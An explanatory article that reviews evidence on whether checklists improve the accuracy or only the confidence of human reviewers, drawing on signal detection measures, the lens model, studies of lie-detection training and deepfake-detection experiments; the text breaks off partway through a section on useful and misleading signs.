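# Do checklists make human overseers more accurate or only more confident?

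## What is a checklist for judgement, and how are accuracy and confidence measured?

A checklist is a short written list that a person works through while doing a task or before giving a verdict. Surgeons and pilots use checklists to make sure they have carried out every step of a routine. Doctors, fact-checkers and people who review the output of artificial intelligence (AI) systems also use checklists for judgement, which help them decide whether a diagnosis fits, a story is true or an answer is sound. Researchers can test whether these checklists make their users more accurate or only more confident.

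Suppose a company's chatbot drafts replies to customers, and a reviewer approves or rejects each draft. The company gives her a checklist: look for invented quotations, check that the sums add up, and ask whether the reply answers the question. She rates her confidence in each verdict from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certain), and a colleague checks every verdict rated below 70%. The checklist could have three effects, which may all feel the same to her. It could help her tell bad drafts from good ones, which benefits the company. It could lead her to reject more drafts of every quality, so that she catches more bad replies but also throws away more good ones. Or it could raise her confidence without changing her verdicts, so that fewer of her mistakes reach the colleague and the company is worse off than it was without the checklist.

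### Checklists for action and checklists for judgement

Checklists owe most of their reputation to aviation and surgery. *Design approaches for developing quality checklists in healthcare organizations* (2025) traces their spread to an aircraft accident in 1935. Two expert pilots died because nobody had released the gust lock before take-off, which left the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, inoperable. Boeing then wrote checklists so that pilots would complete critical tasks. The best-known medical example is a 19-item list for operating theatres, which hospitals in eight cities, one in each, adopted for the study *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009). Major complications fell from 11% to 7% and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%, according to NEJM Clinician's *Simple checklist reduces postoperative complications* (2009). The researchers compared the three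 months before the list was introduced with the three months after, so other changes in the hospitals could explain part of the fall.

The pilots of 1935 were experts, and releasing a gust lock takes no judgement. *Checklists*, a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), classes failures like theirs as slips, which come from distraction, fatigue or lapses in concentration. Mistakes are failures of planning and problem-solving, often from lack of experience or training. A list works well against slips because it stops people from skipping a step they know how to do.

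A 2020 AHRQ review of checklists for diagnosis compared typical checklist items. A famous list for preventing infections from central lines (tubes in large veins) starts with "Wash your hands with soap", while a typical diagnostic checklist includes "What else can it be?" A nurse can tell whether she has washed her hands, but the diagnostic question gives a doctor no hint about which diagnosis he has missed. A reviewer of chatbot replies has the same problem if her list includes checking whether every claim in the draft is true, since that is what she finds hard to tell. Strong evidence also supported each item on the infection and surgery lists, whereas a list of warning signs for AI output may be based on a handful of examples.

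So the fall in surgical deaths is not evidence that a checklist will improve judgement. AHRQ found the direct evidence on diagnostic checklists mixed and judged them not ready for clinical use. Some checklists for judgement may still work, and they vary widely in what users must do.

### Four kinds of list

A cue list names signs to look for. For deepfakes, which are synthetic videos or recordings that imitate a real person, these might be poorly rendered eyes, odd skin textures and imperfect lip-syncing. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) mentions all three as common flaws.

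A candidate list names possible answers, or possible faults, for the user to consider. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, gave medical students a list of 17 diagnoses for patients who were short of breath. They wrote two versions, each of which included the correct diagnosis for three of the six test patients. A list's coverage is the share of cases whose correct answer appears on it, so each version had 50% coverage.

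A procedure list gives steps to follow, such as leaving a website and looking up what others say about it before trusting it. The steps can also be purely mental. For example, "SLOW", a memory aid for doctors that AHRQ describes, consists of four questions, starting with "Sure about that? Why?"

A rubric is a set of criteria, sometimes with scores or weights, that a person uses to rate an output. *Effectiveness of applying clinical simulation scenarios and integrating information technology* describes a nursing course in which examiners used scoring sheets to give students two points for each required action they completed fully, one for partial completion and none for an omission. A rubric for chatbot replies might score factual accuracy, completeness and tone in the same way.

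Real checklists often mix cues, steps and criteria. The employer's checklist in the hypothetical case has a cue (fabricated quotations), a step (check the sums) and a criterion (does the reply answer the question?).

### Hit rate, false-alarm rate, discrimination and threshold

Measuring a reviewer's accuracy takes at least two numbers. The hit rate is the share of faulty items she flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items she flags. Neither means much alone. A reviewer who flags everything, for example, has a hit rate of 100%.

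Signal detection theory converts the shares of faulty and sound drafts that the reviewer rejects into two more useful quantities, her ability to tell the drafts apart and the level of suspicion at which she rejects one. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard account. Faulty drafts arouse more suspicion on average than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap. The reviewer rejects a draft when her suspicion passes a threshold. If she lowers the threshold, she catches more faulty drafts but also rejects more sound ones. To catch more faulty drafts and reject fewer sound ones, she has to become better at telling them apart, so that the ranges overlap less.

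Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the average suspicion for faulty items and the average for sound ones, in units of standard deviation:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area to its left. Half the area lies left of the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies left of the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the rater cannot tell faulty items from sound ones at all.

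The threshold, c, comes from the same two numbers:

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

It is 0 when the rater leans neither way, positive when she is reluctant to flag and negative when she is quick to flag.

Suppose now that the reviewer's list has the following effect.

| | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 40% |
| d′ | 1.09 | 1.09 |
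| c | +0.29 | −0.29 |
| Verdicts right, if half the drafts are faulty | 70% | 70% |
| Verdicts right, if one draft in ten is faulty | 78% | 62% |
| Verdicts right, if nine drafts in ten are faulty | 62% | 78% |

She is no better at telling faulty drafts from sound ones with the list. She catches a third more of the faulty drafts because she has become readier to reject. The percentage of right verdicts is a poor guide because it depends on the proportion of faulty drafts in the test. In the last two rows, the same change in her reviewing appears as a loss of 16 points in one and a gain of 16 points in the other. A test made up entirely of faulty drafts would show a gain of 20 points and make the list look like a success.

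The distinction matters in practice. In the 1940s, radiologists found that colleagues classified the same X-ray differently, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that differing thresholds were later found to be part of the cause. To correct this, radiologists learned to go through all the images with a low threshold and then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high one. More training in anatomy would not have corrected the differences in threshold.

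d′ has limits of its own. It is independent of the threshold only if suspicion follows a bell curve for both sorts of item, with the same spread, and plain yes-or-no verdicts cannot show whether that holds. Graded ratings can. A researcher treats each step of the rating scale in turn as the threshold, plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each, and measures the area under the resulting curve. An area of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The area equals the share of pairs, one faulty item and one sound, in which the rater would pick out the faulty one. Small tests bring another difficulty, since z(100%) is infinite and a reviewer who catches ten faults out of ten has no finite d′. A common repair adds half a hit and one faulty item to the count, which makes it 10.5 out of 11, or 95%, and treats false alarms and sound items in the same way.

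### Calibration and the other measures of confidence

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of verdicts that are right. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the example of a weather forecaster whose average forecast is a 60% chance of rain. The forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 60% of days in the long run. Under a stricter test, the match must hold at each level of confidence, so verdicts given with 80% confidence must be right 80% of the time.

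The simplest summary is the overconfidence gap, which is mean confidence minus mean accuracy in percentage points. Because it uses only averages, overconfidence in some verdicts can cancel underconfidence in others. Expected calibration error, a measure common in machine learning, avoids this. The researcher groups verdicts by stated confidence, finds the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages these differences, weighted by group size.

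Confidence resolution is how much more confident a rater is when right than when wrong. Kämmer and colleagues computed it as mean confidence in right answers minus mean confidence in wrong ones. Confidence was rated from 10 to 100, so the difference could range from −90 to +90. Double (2025), in *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, calls the same difference "discrimination", which is easy to confuse with d′.

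The Brier score is the average of (f − o)², where f is the stated confidence as a fraction and o is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and someone who always states 50% confidence scores 0.25. Fleming and Lau break the score down into the variance of the outcomes, plus the calibration error, minus a term for how well the confidence levels separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

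A reviewer can do well on these measures and still be useless. Suppose two reviewers each check the same 100 drafts, ten of which are faulty. The first approves every draft and always gives her confidence as 90%. She is right 90 times, so her overconfidence gap and expected calibration error are both zero, but she catches no faults, and by the usual convention her d′ is 0. The second catches nine of the ten faulty drafts and wrongly rejects nine of the 90 sound ones. He is also right 90 times, and his d′ is 2.56, but he always gives his confidence as 60%, so his gap is −30 points and his expected calibration error is 30 points. The first reviewer also has the better Brier score, 0.09 compared with 0.18.

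Fleming and Lau describe a third pattern. A woman answering general-knowledge questions gets 60% right, giving 90% confidence to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one. Her mean confidence is 86%, so the gap between her confidence and her accuracy is 26 points. Yet anyone who knew her habits could pick out every error, because she gives 80% only when she is wrong. An employer who wants to send doubtful verdicts to a colleague would find her ratings more useful than the perfectly calibrated 90s of the reviewer who approves everything, since a cut-off between 80% and 90% would catch all her errors.

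These measures require a confidence rating for every item, not just one overall question at the end, such as "How well did you do?" Fleming and Lau point out that researchers cannot use a single rating to distinguish a general habit of sounding confident from an inability to notice one's errors. They also warn that the same person shows better resolution on easy tasks than on hard ones, so a checklist that improves accuracy may improve resolution as a by-product. To correct for this, they recommend calculating the d′ that the confidence ratings would imply if the rater had ideal insight, and dividing it by her actual d′. A result of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind the verdicts was lost by the time she rated her confidence.

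### Five results a checklist can have

The best result is better discrimination: d′ rises because users now separate faulty items from sound ones more reliably.

A checklist can instead move the threshold, so that c changes and d′ does not. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research in which the wording of jury instructions about reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell the guilty from the innocent. The shift can also make people less suspicious. In *An Investigation of Diagnostic Accuracy and Confidence Associated with Diagnostic Checklists* (2016), therapists with checklists for mental disorders made fewer false diagnoses but could miss more real disorders. Greater reluctance to diagnose produces that pattern, whether or not discrimination also changes.

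A checklist may also increase agreement, which is how often raters give the same verdict. Agreement can rise without anyone becoming more accurate. For example, if a checklist warns every reviewer that long replies are padded, they may all reject the same long but sound reply.

Users may also become more confident, as the therapists did. This is harmful if they were already overconfident, because it widens the gap between their confidence and their accuracy, but a ten-point rise is welcome in someone who was underconfident by ten points.

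The checklist may also have no effect, but this is hard to establish because small studies cannot rule out a modest one. If a single reviewer judges 20 faulty and 20 sound drafts, a measured d′ of 1.09 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.8.

These results can occur together, so a study has to measure several things at once. It needs both faulty and sound items, and the researchers must know which are which. It also needs a comparison group that judges the same items without the checklist, preferably with people randomly assigned to the two groups. Each person must give a verdict and a percentage confidence rating for every item. Measuring agreement requires several people to judge each item.

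Published studies often report less, or combine accuracy and confidence in one measure. Somoray and colleagues reviewed 40 studies of how well people detect deepfakes and found so many different measures that they could hardly compare the results. In one experiment they cover, by Groh and colleagues, a participant who was right and 82% confident received an accuracy score of 0.82. A participant who gave the same right answer with more confidence would therefore have scored as more accurate.

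## Why would a short list change a person's accuracy or confidence?

Accuracy and confidence can diverge because they depend on different things. A list makes a reviewer more accurate if it directs her to evidence that distinguishes faulty items from sound ones, or if it gets her to weigh that evidence the same way each time. Her confidence depends on how much evidence she seems to have and how consistent it seems. A list can make the evidence seem more plentiful and more consistent without adding any.

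### What a cue is worth

A cue's value is its likelihood ratio, the share of faulty items that show it divided by the share of sound items that show it. If 30% of faulty chatbot drafts and 10% of sound ones contain a quotation without a source, the ratio is 3.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are faulty, and the cue appears in 30 of the faulty drafts and 90 of the 900 sound ones. A reviewer who finds the cue should raise her estimate that the draft is faulty from 10% to 25%, because 30 of the 120 drafts with the cue are faulty. If the cue is absent, her estimate should fall only to about 8%, because 70 of the 880 drafts without it are faulty. Odds give the 25% figure more quickly. The cue is three times as common in faulty drafts as in sound ones, so finding it raises the odds of a fault from 1:9 to 3:9, which is 25%.

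So even a fairly good cue leaves the draft more likely to be sound than faulty. If the reviewer rejected every draft with an unsourced quotation and approved the rest, she would reject three sound drafts for each faulty one she caught. Her d′ would be 0.76, lower than the 1.09 of the reviewer without a list in the earlier example. The cue improves her accuracy if she adds it to her other evidence, but can reduce it if she relies on the cue alone. If she was already noticing unsourced quotations, putting them on a list does little more than remind her to look for them.

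The ratio also applies only to the kind of item it was measured on, and it can fall towards 1 if developers train an AI to avoid the cue.

Research on lying shows how weak a plausible cue can be. *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research* (Levine, 2018) compares four meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. They express each cue's strength as d, the difference between lies and truths in standard deviations. Across 32 studies, the d for eye contact was 0.01, though people all over the world believe that liars avoid it. Among cues studied at least ten times, the two strongest were a lack of detail and an uncertain manner of speaking, both with a d of 0.30. If such a cue follows a bell curve, and a listener calls "lie" whenever it passes the midpoint between the two averages, its likelihood ratio is about 1.3 and she is right about 56% of the time.

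Early estimates were much higher. A 1981 meta-analysis put the effect for voice pitch at 2.26, but a larger one in 2003 put it at 0.21. The estimate for pupil dilation fell from 1.49 to 0.39. Levine finds that effects generally shrink as studies accumulate, which is a reason to doubt any list compiled from a few striking examples.

### The lens model

A likelihood ratio describes one cue. The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, describes a person who judges many cases from several cues at once. She cannot see the truth directly and has to infer it from the cues, as if through a lens. Imagine that a researcher fits two formulas to the same set of drafts. One predicts each draft's true quality from the cues, and the other predicts the reviewer's rating from the same cues. Tucker's lens model equation of 1964 connects the two:

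r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

- r_a is achievement, the correlation between her ratings and the true quality.
- R_e is the predictability of the cases, the correlation between the true quality and the first formula's predictions.
- R_s is her consistency, the correlation between her ratings and the second formula's predictions.
- G is her knowledge of the cues, the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high when she gives each cue about the weight it deserves.
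- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive when she picks up something real that the formulas miss.

| Case | R_e | G | R_s | C | r_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.34 |
| More consistent | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.43 |
| More consistent, with perfect knowledge of the cues | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.54 |
| More consistent, but with unpredictable cases | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.14 |
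| Starting point, with insight beyond the cues | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.51 |

A list can raise R_s, because the reviewer looks for the same things in the hundredth draft as in the first. A formula that computes the verdict from the cues has an R_s of 1, which is the appeal of the statistical rules some doctors use. A list can also raise G, because she can learn from it which cues matter. It cannot raise R_e, because the listed cues contain only so much information about the draft, however carefully she uses them.

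The last row shows how a list could do harm. This reviewer is inconsistent, but she has a feel for bad drafts that goes beyond the cues, and her achievement is 0.51. If a list makes her more consistent but she stops attending to anything not on it, R_s rises to 0.9, C falls to 0, and her achievement drops to 0.43.

Like d′, r_a does not measure a person's threshold. If the reviewer became ten points more suspicious of every draft, the correlation would not change.

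Karelaia and Hogarth, in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected the terms of this equation from five decades of experiments, covering about 250 different tasks, and found fairly high achievement on average. Lie detection is a much harder task. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail*, cite an average of 54% correct over 206 studies, where guessing gives 50%. They used the lens model to test whether people rely on the wrong cues or the right cues are too weak, and concluded that weak cues were the main problem. A list of the right cues would therefore improve accuracy little, because even those cues are only weakly related to whether someone is lying.

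### How confidence can rise by itself

Now suppose the reviewer's list has two items, a quotation without a source and a claim without a reference, and that the same drafts show both. Once she has ticked the first item, the second adds no information, so the right estimate is still 25%. But if she treats the two as independent, she multiplies the odds by 3 twice, from 1:9 to 9:9, and puts the chance that the draft is faulty at 50%. A third item of the same sort would raise her estimate to 75%.

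The mistake also makes the absence of cues seem more reassuring than it should. If five independent cues of this strength are all absent, the chance of a fault falls from 10% to about 3%. If the five always occur together, it falls only to 8%, the same as for one cue. A reviewer who ticks off five such items and finds nothing may feel she has been thorough, though she has in effect made only one check.

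This kind of overlap is common. Levine points out that cues to lying come in groups and that people respond to the overall impression. A nervous man may fidget, hesitate and look away, and an observer would then tick three items that all reflect his nervousness.

In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) tested how people react to such overlap. They asked participants to predict students' grades from pairs of aptitude test scores, and told them that all the tests predicted college performance equally well, but that the two tests in one pair were highly correlated and the two in the other were not. Half the participants saw the labels of the pairs reversed, so the names of the tests could not explain the result.

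The uncorrelated pair predicts better because each test adds information the other lacks. If every test correlates 0.4 with grades, two uncorrelated tests together correlate about 0.57 with grades, while two tests that correlate 0.8 with each other reach only 0.42. Yet participants were more confident when they predicted from the correlated pair, across the full range of predicted grades. Correlated scores tend to agree, and people take agreement as a sign that a prediction is safe. Kahneman and Tversky called this unwarranted confidence the illusion of validity. They add that it often persists in people who know about it. For example, interviewers feel sure of their impressions of a candidate even when they know how poorly interviews predict performance. Warning reviewers that their list has overlapping items may therefore not be enough.

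Simply having more information can also raise a person's confidence. In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), Stuart Oskamp gave 32 judges, eight of them clinical psychologists, the history of one real patient in four instalments. After each instalment, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him, with five options each, and stated their confidence. Between the first instalment and the last, their mean confidence rose from 33% to 53%, but their accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%. The study used a single patient, who may have been unusually hard to judge.

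In three later studies, reported in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008) also found that confidence rose more than accuracy as people received more information. In one study, experts on college football predicted the results of games, according to The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011). Tsai and colleagues suggest that people do not allow for their limited ability to use the extra information. Extra information can even make predictions worse. In a betting experiment in *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), sports fans who knew the teams' names earned less than fans who did not, but still believed that the names helped them.

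These experiments gave people more facts, whereas a checklist usually directs them to facts already in front of them. The findings plausibly extend to checklists, since each item turns some feature of the draft into a separate piece of apparent evidence, but this still needs a direct test.

A list can also shift the reviewer's threshold for rejecting a draft. Suppose she has five independent cues, each with the same 30% and 10% rates, and rejects a draft if she finds any of them. She catches 83% of the faulty drafts but also rejects 41% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, 100 of them faulty, she rejects 83 faulty drafts and 369 sound ones, so most of her rejections are mistakes. She discriminates better than she would with one cue, since d′ rises from 0.76 to 1.19, but c falls from +0.90 to −0.37, which means she is much readier to reject. She would do better to require two or three ticks,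 or to weigh each one, but she would not learn that from a list with a box beside every fault.

### Lie-detection training as a test

Police training in lie detection is a nearly ideal case for separating a checklist's effect on accuracy from its effect on confidence. The Reid Technique, a widely taught American method of interrogation, includes a set of behaviours that are supposed to distinguish liars from truthful suspects. In *A critical appraisal of modern police interrogations*, Kassin (2006) reports that investigators learn to look for long pauses, rehearsed answers, averted eyes, slouching and an anxious or guarded attitude. The people who wrote its manual claim that training can produce 85% accuracy, but several of the visual cues do not predict lying. A list of cues with likelihood ratios close to 1 can do little to improve accuracy, but it could still raise confidence.

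For *I'm Innocent!* (1999), Kassin and Fong had sixteen people each commit one of four mock crimes, such as shoplifting or breaking into a computer, or do something similar but innocent. The researchers then interrogated all sixteen on video and gave them an incentive to deny everything. They randomly assigned some of forty student observers to training with videotapes and written materials from the Reid Technique, and gave the others no training. All forty watched the interrogation tapes and decided who was lying.

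Observers generally could not tell the guilty from the innocent. The trained observers were less accurate and more confident than the untrained ones, and they gave more reasons for their verdicts. Kassin later reported that training also made them more inclined to judge suspects guilty.

So confidence can rise while accuracy falls. The extra reasons are consistent with people counting cues without asking what each is worth, but the experiment cannot establish this. The trained observers may have been more confident simply because the course looked professional. It is less clear why accuracy fell. Useless cues alone would leave people guessing. If people cannot tell the guilty from the innocent and half the suspects are guilty, extra suspicion would also leave them guessing, because they would gain as many correct verdicts on the guilty as they lost on the innocent. Perhaps the training drew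 attention away from something the untrained observers were using, as with the reviewer whose C fell to 0. With 40 observers and 16 suspects, chance may also have contributed.

In *He's Guilty!*, Meissner and Kassin (2002) extended the test to professionals. They showed 44 American and Canadian investigators one of two tapes, each with four guilty and four innocent suspects, and compared them with 20 trained and 20 untrained students. The investigators rated their confidence higher on a 1-to-10 scale than either group of students did, but they were no better at telling liars from truthful suspects. In this sample and in earlier studies, Meissner and Kassin found that training and experience did not change how well people told the two apart, but made them more likely to answer "deceit". The investigators were not randomly assigned to police careers, though, so they may have been more suspicious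 and self-assured to begin with.

*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) pooled 30 studies that compared trained and untrained people. Training raised overall accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations, enough to put the average trained person ahead of about 63% of untrained people. Kassin and Fong's result is therefore not typical of training, at least for accuracy.

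The gains were larger when people learned cues in what a speaker says, such as the amount of detail, and small when they learned cues in gestures or tone of voice. The route to accuracy would predict this, because in Levine's figures detail is one of the stronger cues and most gestures are worthless. Hauch and colleagues also note that some courses taught people to look for more of a behaviour that liars show less of. In the lens model, such teaching would lower G.

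In the eleven studies that reported lies and truths separately, accuracy rose by 0.42 standard deviations on lies but only 0.06 on truths. If training had only made people more suspicious, accuracy on truths would have fallen, so the trained groups probably became somewhat better at telling lies from truths and also more suspicious. When courses taught signs of honesty instead of signs of lying, only accuracy on truths improved. Training therefore seems to improve accuracy mainly on the kind of statement its cues describe.

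Training makes people more confident, which matters in lie detection because more confident people are no more likely to be right. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar*, analysed 108 studies with 16,537 participants and found no significant relation between people's confidence and their accuracy. A police chief would therefore not get more accurate judgments by giving the hardest interviews to the most confident detective.

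### What the experiments should find

If this account is right, lists should improve discrimination when their cues are strong and people do not already use them. Lists should do little for experts who know the cues, or for anyone judging fakes that no longer show them. Listing only faults should also make people more willing to flag items, and adding signs of soundness should offset this.

Confidence should depend more on how many items people tick, and on how well the ticks agree, than on whether the items are valid cues. The cleanest test would be to give one group a list of valid cues and another group an equally long list of useless ones. If both groups become equally confident, the act of checking is what raises confidence. Confidence resolution, or how well confidence separates correct judgments from incorrect ones, should then stay poor, because people tick items in both kinds of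 case.

A list of candidate answers may lower confidence. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people feel confident when their chosen answer fits the evidence better than the alternatives. A doctor who reads a list of rival diagnoses has more answers to compare with her own, and some may fit the patient just as well.

Procedure lists should improve accuracy most when they send people to evidence outside the item they are judging. Five features of a web page may all reflect its designer's skill, but an independent organisation's account of the site is much less likely to share that source of error.

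## Do written lists of telltale signs help people spot deepfakes?

Written lists of telltale signs seem to help people spot deepfakes only slightly, if at all. In three experiments, people with a list were on average one to five percentage points more accurate than people without one. In two of the three, people with the list were also more inclined to call an item fake. Confidence rose a little or not at all. Most of the fakes came from generators worse than today's best, so the same lists may help less now.

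### Detection without a list

In *Fooled twice*, Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra (2021) showed 210 people 16 videos of unfamiliar actors, each about ten seconds long. They told participants that half the videos were deepfakes and checked that everyone had understood. Participants were right 57.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were poor at telling the two kinds of video apart (average d′ 0.48) and reluctant to call a video fake (average c +0.52), so they judged 67.4% of the videos authentic. Their confidence averaged about 78%, roughly 20 points higher than their accuracy.

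Köbis and colleagues also tried to motivate people to work harder. One group read a passage about the harm deepfakes can do, and another could earn £3 for correctly judging a randomly chosen video. Neither did better than the control group. More than 75% of participants rated their motivation at 6 or 7 out of 7, so lack of effort was probably not the problem. If people were trying hard but did not know what to look for, a cue list should help.

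### Effects on accuracy and suspicion

Somoray and Miller (2023), in *Providing detection strategies to improve human detection of deepfakes*, tested such a list on 454 people, recruited mostly through Reddit and Facebook. Everyone judged 20 short videos, knowing that half were fake. The fakes came from the same public collection that Köbis and colleagues used, and earlier research had rated them difficult or very difficult to detect. Before starting, a randomly chosen half of the participants read ten strategies from the MIT Media Lab. These included checking whether the skin looks too smooth or too wrinkled, whether it looks as old as the hair and eyes, and whether a moustache or beard looks natural.

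People with the list of strategies were right 61% of the time, and people without it were right 60% of the time, a difference of 0.11 standard deviations. With about 225 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −0.07 to 0.30 standard deviations, or from a loss of one percentage point to a gain of four. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit but not a small one. The list also did not make people markedly more suspicious, since both groups called about half the videos real.

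Some of the control group may have already known the tips, because people posted detection advice in the comments under the study's advertisements. Somoray and Miller also suggest that motivated viewers notice odd faces without being told to, because people are good at perceiving a face as a whole. The time a person spent on each video had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.03), so a list that only slowed people down would probably not make them more accurate.

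A list had clearer effects in Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022), *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*. The researchers showed each of 280 people 20 faces, drawn at random from 50 photographs of real people and 50 faces generated by the program StyleGAN2. They did not tell participants how many of each kind to expect, and offered a bonus to the better-performing half.

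The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Two groups read a list of ten telltale signs, such as mismatched earrings, strange clothing fabric and impossible backgrounds, and one of those groups also saw the names of the signs under every face. A third group looked at 20 example fakes without any advice. The control group spent the time ranking greetings and thank-you messages.

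| Group | People | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Overall accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 72 | 51.8% | 31.6% | 59.7% | 0.52 | +0.22 |
| Example fakes only | 65 | 62.0% | 40.4% | 60.5% | 0.55 | −0.03 |
| Advice once | 82 | 62.3% | 34.2% | 64.2% | 0.72 | +0.05 |
| Advice with reminders | 61 | 69.1% | 39.5% | 64.3% | 0.76 | −0.12 |

With advice and reminders, people correctly identified more of the fakes (69.10%, up from 51.75%) but fewer of the real faces (60.49%, down from 68.40%). Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups.

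The values of d′ and c in the table are rough estimates from the group averages, treating each group as one rater. Bray and colleagues did not publish them. By these estimates, reminders raised d′ from 0.52 to 0.76 and lowered c from +0.22 to −0.12, so people became better at telling real faces from fake ones and more willing to call a face fake.

The evidence for the change in threshold is stronger than the evidence for the gain in discrimination. Both groups saw about ten fakes among their 20 faces, but the control group labelled an average of 8.4 faces as fake and the group with reminders 10.9, a significant difference. When Bray and colleagues calculated d′ for each participant, the groups did not differ significantly, though the result fell only just short (F = 2.46, where about 2.64 was needed).

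That test checks for any difference among four groups, so it is not very sensitive to a modest benefit from advice. Taken together, the people who read the advice were 4.5 points more accurate than the control group, with a margin of error of about ±4 points. This comparison deserves some caution, because it is easy to find a favourable one after seeing the results.

Greater suspicion did no harm here because half the faces were fake and the control group flagged too few. It would do more harm where fakes are rare.

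Each of Bray's signs came with two example images, so the experiment tested slightly more than a written list. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) included a group that read only text. These 188 Americans read five short hints, each on its own page, about errors such as merged fingers, physically impossible shadows and people who look too perfect. They and a control group of 187 then judged 15 images, ten of them fake.

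The hints raised the share of fakes that people spotted from 61.3% to 68.8%, while correct verdicts on real images barely changed, from 84.0% to 83.0%. The same rough calculation gives a d′ of 1.28 without the hints and 1.44 with them, and a c of +0.35 and +0.23. For real images, the data are compatible with anything from a four-point improvement to a six-point decline, so the hints may have made people less accurate on those images by an amount the experiment was too small to detect.

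The benefit may also fade. Two weeks later, people who had read the hints spotted 68.1% of a new set of fakes, compared with 63.5% for the control group, but the difference was no longer significant. About a quarter of participants had dropped out by then, which made a lasting effect harder to detect.

The three experiments contradict each other less than they seem to, because Somoray and Miller's range of −1 to +4 points comes close to the gains of four to five points in the other two. Their list may also have been less suited to the fakes they used. Bray and colleagues chose signs that StyleGAN2 images often show, whereas Somoray and Miller gave general advice about deepfakes and tested it on ones that were hard to spot.

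The wider evidence is also mixed. Somoray and colleagues reviewed research up to December 2023 and found two studies, including Somoray and Miller's, in which basic written tips brought no improvement. People did improve in a third study, but they also received feedback after every trial, so feedback may add something that a list lacks. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) found that training made analysts better at telling real images from AI-generated ones.

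### Effects on confidence

Somoray and Miller's list did not change participants' confidence. Both groups' confidence in their answers averaged 74% per video, about 13 points above their accuracy. But both groups underestimated their total score. At the end, they guessed that they had judged about ten of the 20 videos correctly, fewer than the 12 they got right.

Somoray and Miller offer two explanations for the 13-point gap. People may trust what is in front of them but fall back on the odds of guessing when they think about the whole test. Or part of the gap may come from the rating scale, which ran from 50% to 100%. People who avoid the ends of such a scale will give answers near its midpoint of 75%.

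In Bray's experiment, people who read the advice once were slightly more confident than the control group, averaging 7.18 compared with 6.77 on a nine-point scale. People who also saw constant reminders of the list were just as accurate as those who read it once, but their confidence averaged only 6.80, so the reminders evidently did not make them more confident.

Confidence rose almost entirely in verdicts of "fake", from 5.92 in the control group to 6.99 among people who read the advice once. Confidence in verdicts of "real" stayed at about 7.2. The advice may have had this effect because a list of faults gives people something to point to when they call a face fake.

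The group averages also give a rough estimate of how reliable each kind of verdict was. Assuming half the faces were fake, the control group's "fake" verdicts were right about 62% of the time and its "real" verdicts about 59%. For people who read the advice once, the figures were about 65% and 64%. So confidence in "fake" verdicts rose by more than a point on the scale, while their reliability hardly changed. However, the control group had been less confident in its "fake" verdicts than in its "real" ones without good reason, and the advice nearly removed that difference.

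This may partly explain why people's confidence tracked their accuracy more closely when they had the advice. Bray and colleagues measured this for each person with a correlation between confidence and whether the verdicts were right. It averaged 0.06 in the control group (indistinguishable from zero), 0.21 in the group that read the advice once and 0.14 in the group that got reminders. At 0.21, when a person gave different ratings to a right verdict and a wrong one, the right one had the higher rating about 60% of the time, compared with 53% at 0.06. Someone who rechecked only the low-confidence verdicts would still miss many of the errors.

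The nine-point scale cannot show whether people were overconfident, because a rating of 7 does not stand for any particular chance of being right. Geissler and colleagues' measure has a similar weakness. They asked for one confidence rating at the end, from 0 ("not confident at all") to 100 ("very confident"). The average rating was 68.0 without the hints and 72.8 with them, but the difference was not statistically significant. Accuracy over all 15 images rose by nearly the same amount, from about 69% to 74%.

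So none of these experiments reproduced the result of the Reid training, which left student observers more confident but less accurate. The deepfake lists were short, took minutes to read, and included at least some valid signs.

### Useful and misleading signs

Bray and colleagues asked participants to explain every verdict. The explanations show whether people used the advice and how well each sign worked. People who had read the list cited its signs more often, both when they correctly called a face fake and when they mistook a real face for a fake.

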